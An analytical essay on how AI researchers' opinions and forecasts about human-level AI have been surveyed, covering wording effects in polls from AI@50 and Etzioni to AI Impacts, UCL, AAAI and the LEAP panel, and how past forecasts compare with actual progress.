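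Arrhenius is a favorable example because he turned out to be right. Henry Adams was speculating in the same years when he proposed his law of acceleration, and a looser standard would have accepted both of them. Unlike Adams, Arrhenius had physics to support his speculation, but the two kinds of speculation are often harder to tell apart at the time.

Cotra is not neutral herself, and she publishes her forecasts. Her essay is more useful for explaining why other people don't. If two researchers each privately give human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040, one may write "40%" in a survey and the other may leave the question blank because she doesn't regard her hunch as expert knowledge. Only the first then appears to have a timeline, even though both believe the same thing.

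### Planning without a forecast

People who refuse to forecast may still have to make decisions that depend on the forecast. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a scheme that would save $20 billion if human-level AI arrived within ten years, and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth the money if the chance of arrival is above 5%. A minister who refuses to estimate that chance still has to decide whether to spend the money. If she doesn't spend it because she thinks nobody can predict the future, she is acting as though the chance were below 5%.

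A decision-maker can decline to forecast without harm if the best plan is the same for every probability she considers plausible, even if these range from 10% to 90%. Müller and Bostrom's conclusion, for example, gives no date. They ask only for more research on the risks of superintelligence, which is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the chance is small.

Kapoor and Narayanan also look for plans that would be useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or never. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For instance, they would pay security experts to find weaknesses in the software of hospitals and power grids, and would improve the screening of synthetic biology orders.

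But their case for relying mainly on resilience, and for worrying less about the speed of progress, depends on a forecast. They write in the 2025 guide that they see no need to imagine a more distant future "since we reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. They also claim there that their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. So they are betting that no sudden break will come before people have time to react, which may be reasonable but is still an opinion about the future.

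Narayanan accepts that individuals face the same problem. He says people who expect AI to replace their work within a few years may do best to make money quickly, while those who expect it to amplify their abilities should spend the time building skills. He told his audience that "each one of us has to decide which camp we're in," or at least where we are on the spectrum.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper associated with the Institute for Law & AI, proposes responding to deep uncertainty by keeping options open across a broad range of scenarios. Its first assumption is that there is "a real possibility" within ten years of AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Accepting this assumption requires some view about AI's future, though a much weaker one than predicting a date.

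### What a midpoint answer means

Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree that human-level AI will arrive by 2050, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle of the scale. People could choose the middle because they:

- put the chance at about 50%
- have never thought about it
- think the question is confused
- have an opinion but don't think the evidence is good enough to state it
- would say yes under one definition and no under another, as Narayanan might

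A belief about whether human-level AI will arrive by a given date is balanced only if it puts the chance at about 50%, and even that belief isn't neutral. For example, a 50% chance by 2050 is close to the 2023 survey's headline forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and most people would call that forecast enthusiastic.

A separate "don't know" option would help, though some people with an opinion would probably choose it to save effort. People who reject the question also need their own option. Müller and Bostrom's invitation urged people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but they had little chance to say so on the form apart from a comments field. Nearly 18% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI. Unless most of the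 30 left the dates blank, many of them gave a year for something they had said no method would ever help bring about. Some may have taken the option to mean that no single method would be enough, and others may have filled in a year because they were asked for one.

How midpoint answers are counted can also change a survey's headline result. If 40 people out of 100 agree, 25 disagree and 35 choose the middle, then 62% of those who took a side agree, compared with 40% of all respondents. Readers interpreting the share of neutral answers in a survey such as the one from University College London (UCL) need to know whether its percentages cover all respondents or only those who took a side, and whether respondents had another way to say that they didn't know.

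## How many researchers hold each view?

In polls that asked researchers whether human-level AI will ever arrive, between 1% and 41% answered "never". Much of that spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded.

### "Never" as one of the choices

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave the field its name. Attendees voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 votes were for "never" and another 41% were for more than 50 years away. The remaining 18% or so were for some time within the next 50 years.

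In Müller and Bostrom's survey six years later, "never" made up only 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% of the answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The AI@50 voters had to pick a single answer. Someone who saw a 60% chance that machines would never get there would presumably have voted "never" in 2006, but in 2012 would have given a year for the 10% chance and "never" for the other two. The 41% from 2006 should therefore be compared with the 4.1%, which is still a tenfold gap. Part of the gap is probably due to the different definitions. "Every aspect of human intelligence" might include humour, taste or even consciousness, while the 2012 definition of HLMI was only about jobs. The respondents also differed, and many of those in 2012 came from AGI conferences.

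Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the 2012 survey represented the field's leading researchers. In 2016 he sent a one-question poll to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gives that title for long-standing contributions to the field. Eighty replied. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

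Etzioni added the last two figures and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline was that experts don't think it is a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, and that "more than 25 years" doesn't mean "too far away to think about".

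Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. Someone who held the median view from the 2012 survey, with HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence some years later, would have had to answer "more than 25 years" in 2016. Etzioni would have counted that answer as evidence against the 2012 survey, even though it matched the survey's median. It would be just as accurate to report that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive.

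The 25% who said "never" are only 20 people, and some of them may have expected machines to match humans but not to far surpass the best humans in everything. Another 113 fellows didn't reply, so the share of all fellows who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those 113 would have, to 69%, if all of them would have.

### Language researchers and their guesses about each other

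A more careful survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), was conducted in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. It covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The target group was people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 such people counted, 327 responded, about 5%.

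Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, but had no middle option, because the organisers wanted to push them to work out where they stood. Those who couldn't judge could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% gave one of these answers on any question, and the published percentages exclude them. The organisers deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should.

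| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% |
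| Some model trained on other data as well, such as images, could do so | 67% |

None of the statements in the survey is about whether AGI is possible. But answers to the first two were closely related. Of the people who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also saw recent models as significant steps towards it, compared with 37% of everyone else. From those figures one can work out roughly how the respondents divided:

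| | Recent models are a significant step | They aren't |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a priority | 43% | 15% |
| It shouldn't | 16% | 26% |

The 26% who answered no to both questions are the closest here to an antagonistic camp, though they could include the neuroscientist from the earlier example if she saw AGI as a matter for another branch of AI. The 16% who saw real progress towards AGI but didn't want their colleagues to make it a priority look more like the neutral experts who have no interest in it as a goal.

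The statements about understanding are closer to the question of whether human-level AI is possible. About a third of respondents denied that any such model could understand language in a non-trivial sense, even with enough data and computing power and with images and sensor readings to learn from. Searle and Fjelland would probably have agreed with them. As with the Chinese room, though, this view concerns understanding, not performance. Answers also varied widely by region. In the United States, 61% of researchers agreed with the text-only version of the statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, so the overall agreement of 51% is probably too high for the field as a whole.

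Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. The guesses were about right on AGI, but on scaling the average guess was 47% when only 17% agreed, the largest error in the survey. The organisers suspect that public excitement about ever-larger models had misled researchers about what their peers believed. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, although the differences were small.

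People who work in a field can be wrong by 30 percentage points about what their colleagues think. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's sense of how big the camps are, including Goertzel's impression of a sceptical majority in 2007, though he may have been right.

### Is AGI inevitable?

The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London (UCL). The team collected the names of everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these authors, and they analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

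Of the respondents, 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose "neither". (Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* words the statement slightly differently, as AI research inevitably leading to AGI.) With this many respondents, the sampling error is only about one and a half percentage points, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether the 96% of invited authors who did not respond think the same way.

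The three figures add up to 100%, so they include neutral respondents. Among those who took a side, 68% agreed, compared with 57% and 58% in the NLP survey, which also leaves out people who didn't take a side. On this basis, agreement was higher in 2024 than in 2022, though the published numbers could suggest that belief in AGI had fallen. The surveys' statements are too different to show a trend in either direction.

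A researcher who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2060 might still disagree that it is "inevitable", because a war, a ban or a collapse in funding could prevent it. Someone who expects AGI in 2400 could strongly agree, because the statement mentions no date. O'Donovan and colleagues also didn't define AGI. We therefore can't treat the 51% who agreed as a count of enthusiasts, or the 24% who disagreed as a count of people who think AGI is impossible.

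Even so, the answers about AGI do seem to reflect a wider outlook on AI. Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, 5% of them named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't consider AGI inevitable. One respondent wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". Another was most worried that people can't see that current AI isn't intelligent at all. But in both groups, most people's main worry was something more ordinary, such as misuse or misinformation.

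O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than people further away. The 25% of researchers who chose the middle would support this if a smaller share of the public did the same, but the paper gives no comparable figure on AGI for the public.

### Scaling, and AGI as a priority

The AAAI survey from early 2025 had fewer respondents (475) but asked about methods and goals. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone wouldn't be enough, and that more than 60% thought human-level reasoning would require combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which encodes logical rules directly.

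The article's headline describes cautious optimism, while its second paragraph describes "a prevailing skepticism". Either description can be defended. People who say what current AI is missing usually think that human-level AI can be built, as Marcus does. But someone could also say that human-level reasoning would require symbolic AI and doubt that anyone will ever successfully combine it with other approaches.

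The result on scaling fits the 17% in the NLP survey fairly well, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and the 2022 statement was about solving problems in language processing rather than AGI. Few researchers in either survey thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough. This is probably the best-supported finding about opinion in the field up to early 2025. It concerns only methods, so someone like LeCun would be in the majority.

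On priorities, 77% of the AAAI respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. These options aren't really alternatives, since someone who very much wants AGI, and wants it to be safe, would have a hard time choosing the second. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the field reject AGI as a goal. The question would have been more informative if it had set AGI against something like better specialised tools, as in the earlier example of the researcher in medical imaging.

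A smaller group wanted to halt AGI research until there are ways to fully control such systems. Most of these apparent opponents of AGI probably think it can be built, because there is little reason to halt research on something impossible.

### Wanting it slower

The same problem affects the most recent result. In early November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

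That figure is higher than in earlier surveys. In the UCL survey, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted after a year of serious incidents and very fast progress. But the three percentages aren't directly comparable, because a person can object to developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still be content with the present speed.

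They are also a poor guide to belief in human-level AI. In 2024, people who thought AGI inevitable tended to favour speed. By the summer of 2026, many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the means to slow down because they thought very capable AI was close. A majority for slowing down could therefore consist of frightened enthusiasts, antagonists who think the money is wasted, or people worried about jobs and fake videos who have no opinion about AGI.

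### One population, several camp sizes

Depending on which question defines it, the antagonistic camp is almost negligible or contains most of the field:

| Answer that might count as antagonistic | Survey | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never", even for a 10% chance of HLMI | Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 170 people from four groups | 1.2% |
| "Never" for a 50% chance of HLMI | Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 170 people from four groups | 4.1% |
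| AGI isn't inevitable | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 authors | 24% |
| Superintelligence will never arrive | Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 fellows | 25% |
| Machines will never simulate every aspect of intelligence | AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference votes | 41% |
| Understanding AGI shouldn't be a significant priority | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 of 6,323 authors | 42% |
| Scaling is unlikely to produce AGI | AAAI, 2025 | 475 members | 76% |
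| An acceptable balance of risk and benefit comes before pursuing AGI | AAAI, 2025 | 475 members | 77% |

Different people answered in each case, but this isn't needed to explain the differences. Here are 100 invented researchers whose opinions never change:

| Opinion | Number | "AGI is inevitable" | "Scaling will produce AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine could ever do it | 5 | Disagree | Unlikely |
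| It's possible, but people may never manage it or may decide not to | 19 | Disagree | Unlikely |
| It would take ideas that nobody has yet, and they may or may not come | 25 | Neither | Unlikely |
| It's coming, by some new method | 27 | Agree | Unlikely |
| It's coming, by present methods | 24 | Agree | Likely |

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 51 agree that AGI is inevitable, 24 disagree and 25 are in the middle, as in the UCL survey. Seventy-six of the same 100 say scaling is unlikely to work, as in the AAAI survey. A journalist could report from the first answer that most researchers believe in AGI, and from the second that three quarters are sceptical, though only five of the 100 think human-level AI is impossible.

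The five could just as well be any number from zero to 24, the total who disagree that AGI is inevitable. Moving people between the first two rows changes neither survey result, because neither question separates people who think AGI is impossible from those who only think it might not happen.

### How many reject human-level AI outright?

The UCL figure sets a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who think AGI is impossible. Anyone who thinks so should disagree that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The true share could be slightly higher, since some who think "general intelligence" makes no sense may have ticked "neither" rather than endorse any statement about it. But it is probably well below 24%, because that figure also includes respondents who think AGI is likely but not inevitable.

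The 2012 survey suggests a low estimate of a few percent. Even the 1.2% who answered "never" when asked when there would be a 10% chance of HLMI may have thought it very unlikely rather than impossible. But the figure was presumably higher among researchers in general, given who was invited and who refused.

A reasonable estimate is that 3% to 20% of publishing AI researchers in 2024 rejected human-level AI outright, with the lower half of that range more likely. The AI@50 and Etzioni polls give higher numbers, but they were older and smaller and concerned more demanding targets. The estimate mostly excludes philosophers and neuroscientists, who supplied several of the arguments for impossibility.

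The sizes of the other two camps are harder to estimate. The only direct figure for neutral researchers is the 25% in the middle of the UCL scale, which combines people who are really uncertain with those who are indifferent or dislike the question. None of these surveys can be used to count enthusiasts, because the definition requires a date as well as a belief. We know only that about half of the UCL respondents met the part of the definition about arrival.

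These figures may already be out of date. Tech Brew points out that the UCL researchers collected their answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues are sure AI won't be able to do soon. Some, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one person's impression, and the 2022 guesses about scaling show how wrong such impressions can be. Still, outright rejection has very likely become rarer since 2024, given what AI has done in mathematics alone.

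## How soon do AI researchers expect it, and how have their forecasts fared?

The earliest well-known poll on the date of human-level AI was conducted in 1972 by Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years, and the median answer was 50, which meant 2022. ChatGPT came out that year, but few people would call it an adult human intelligence, so the median forecast was probably too early. The answer "more than 50" has not yet been proved wrong.

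By January 2015, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. It then ran its own survey and repeated it with nearly identical questions, so its results are the best record of how researchers' forecasts have changed.

### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 of them and offered $50 to take part.

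| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Share of those invited | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Publication venues covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year of 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year of 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The years come from averaging respondents' probability curves, not from the middle respondent. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curves reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation.

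The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The larger sample doesn't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to everyone else. Chance is also an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0001 among respondents asked to name years).

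The forecast date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, a much bigger change in years than for HLMI, but the expected waits for both shrank by about 35%. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Respondents in 2023 seem to have shortened every long wait by a similar share.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Of the 32 that also appeared in 2022, 21 were now expected earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. Of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 were now expected later, so the 2023 respondents thought the 2016 forecasts had been too optimistic for most of these tasks.

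Some of the forecast dates appear to conflict. In 2023, the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2050, three years after the 50% date for machines doing every task better than people. These two dates could be compatible, because people mostly fail at such problems too, so a machine could outdo them without solving any. That explanation doesn't apply to the 2016 forecasts, in which the median respondents gave 40 years for HLMI but 50 years for automating the job of AI researcher, according to AI Impacts.

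AI Impacts also tried to get a date without asking for one. Respondents stated how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction f of the way to human-level performance it had travelled in that time. If T is the number of years worked and progress continues at the same speed, the remaining wait is

T × (1 − f) / f

If a respondent has seen a fifth of the distance to human-level performance in their area covered in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question. The 19-year estimate may be too long because the method ignores acceleration. 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been slower. The estimate may also be too short, because it applies to a typical area and human-level AI requires even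 the slowest area to reach human level.

### Two ways to move the date by decades

In 2023, researchers asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it at 2040, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get their headline year of 2047.

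The 2016 medians show the same conflict. The median answer was 40 years when the question asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when it asked for the chance within 40 years. One possible explanation, which nobody has confirmed, is that people who see "10 years" on the form feel that it calls for a small number and work up from there, whereas people asked for the year of a 10% chance must first imagine that it could happen.

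The 17-year gap between the two forms of the question is larger than the 13-year fall in the forecast between surveys. The fall is still real, because both surveys used both forms, and even the form that produced longer waits gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined answer in 2022.

The gap between forecasts for HLMI and full automation is much larger, at 69 years in 2023. In 2016, the median forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away and a 50% chance of full automation 90 years away. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference, although the two should happen at nearly the same time.

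Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, besides the suspicion that some people answered about adoption:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. To explain 69 years, though, respondents would have to think a major disruption quite likely.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey offers a partial check, because it asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The most popular category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare came third with 56. Manual trades weren't in the top five.
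- Before the question on full automation, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about that very last occupation.

The last reason looks the most convincing. In 2016 the median forecast was 100 years for the occupation that respondents had picked as one of the last to be automated, and 90 years for all occupations. Many respondents seem to have thought of the hardest job they could and then given roughly the same date for everything. It is hard to say whether that makes the later date better. Thinking through examples usually helps, but respondents who picked a job like their own may have overrated how hard it is to automate. AI has since advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

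### Do such surveys presuppose human-level AI?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing anything carefully.

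He is right about the questions on HLMI's consequences, where respondents must first assume that it will exist at some point. The question about its date doesn't require that assumption, since respondents could give a probability of zero for every year or answer that it would never happen. The version in which they estimate how many years it will take to reach a 90% probability may put a subtler pressure on them, because it implies that such a year exists. The version with fixed years doesn't imply this, and it does produce later dates.

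O’Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, object to asking for forecasts at all. They argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its approach "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers". The second complaint seems unfair, because each respondent gave three probabilities or three years, which show more about that person's uncertainty than a tick beside "agree" does. Most of the uncertainty is lost later, when newspapers report a single year.

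The two teams' views on privileged access are closer than they sound. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI but not in forecasting, and that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the answers. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, and that she would rather have the guesses of many informed people than those of whoever is in charge. She adds that nobody should rely on the exact numbers.

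That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't help when sceptics like Dietterich refuse to answer, because their views are then missing from the results. Grace thinks few people refuse as he does. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and only about 15% of those who looked at the questionnaire left without answering anything. But most of the invited researchers never opened it, and their reasons are largely unknown.

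### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. About once a month, the institute questions the same AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The panel is a broader group than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, so its forecasts are not a direct continuation of those surveys.

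The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, by the standards of 2025; and
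- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in the same post describes the bar as "top human performance", which is higher.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

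The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI more likely than not. It assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough chance without that assumption:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. But the multiplication is only strictly valid for one person's probabilities, and the 80% and the 50% may come from different people. Here are three invented experts:

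| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The medians in the first two columns match LEAP's, and their product is 40%, but the median expert's actual chance is 16%. With other numbers, that chance could be above 40%. Calculating the true figure requires the individual answers, so 40% is a fair summary only if it is treated as a rough estimate.

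LEAP's dates are no earlier than 2047, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though LEAP's target leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person. The researchers were told to assume that science continues without disruption, which would make their date somewhat earlier. The 90th-percentile standard and the different mix of people may also help explain why LEAP's dates aren't earlier.

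The question also asks for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, so respondents have to predict a vote. A vote would give the question a clear answer even if no test for AGI could. But an expert who thinks that AGI will exist in 2035, and that her colleagues will argue about the definition until 2045, should answer 2045. And someone who considers AGI a muddled idea could still expect most of the panel to agree one day that it exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 is doubtful.

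The panel's ratings of AI's likely impact have risen since the panel began. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The next two waves covered the harms described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the benefits described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

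### When a predicted vote became a probability

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's prediction for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the panel's choices, not each scenario's probability.

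A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate with 55% of the predicted vote may have a 90% chance of winning. A person's answer to LEAP's question should be

predicted share = Σ P(outcome) × (share of the panel that chooses "rapid" in that outcome)

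The share of the panel that an expert predicts will choose "rapid" equals the probability she gives rapid progress only if the panel is always unanimous. For example, one expert might think there is a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody would. Another might be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of her colleagues will overrate it and choose "rapid". Both should answer 23%, but the first gives rapid progress a 23% chance and the second gives it none.

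One of the report's authors at first defended the format on the grounds that a vote can be checked, so forecasters can be rewarded for accuracy. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a fuller analysis by the blogger titotal, offered another defence, that people often answer more honestly about others than about themselves. Neither point makes the number a probability, and in December 2025 the institute corrected its report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this fault, because it asks for the probability of a majority.

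In the same post, the critic objected that even the slow scenario was too fast. It includes robots that load a dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The critic worried that, with no option for stagnation, respondents might take rapid progress for granted. The institute's author replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Later evidence has favored the institute on software, where METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours only a few months later, but not on robots. The worry about the wording was still reasonable, and the only real way to test it would have been to give half of the panel a scenario in which AI stalls.

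### Old predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dozens of published predictions about when AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that more than a third of the predictions were for a date 15 to 25 years after they were made.

The first finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how a spreadsheet was built and read, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a popular argument against listening to experts, but it doesn't show that experts forecast any better.

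The second finding is behind the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The AI Impacts surveys as a series don't fit the joke, because the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. A constant wait would have moved the date back by a year every year. Taken alone, the 2023 survey's date for HLMI and LEAP's conditional date for AGI do fit, since both were 24 years away.

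### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of narrower events are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Over four months, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. They finished on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

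The outcomes of thirty-eight of the questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, which cover school and competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Experts had given the actual results chances of roughly 20% to 45%, and superforecasters roughly 7% to 20%. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars evidently didn't transfer to AI, at least in those years.

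Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, most of them about a year ahead. Epoch AI found the median forecasts generally good. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%, although the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. The largest error was on a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The respondents chose to take a survey about AI, so they were probably following the field closely.

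The widest comparison is by the writer Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts by researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and himself with the progress of the previous 18 months. Some of the results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
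| Score on a hard programming benchmark at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of LEAP) | Reached by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
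| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were above the average for every group on the panel, so the typical expert missed by more. The time-horizon forecast held up especially poorly. LEAP's panelists made it in the eighth wave, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and before the wave closed METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

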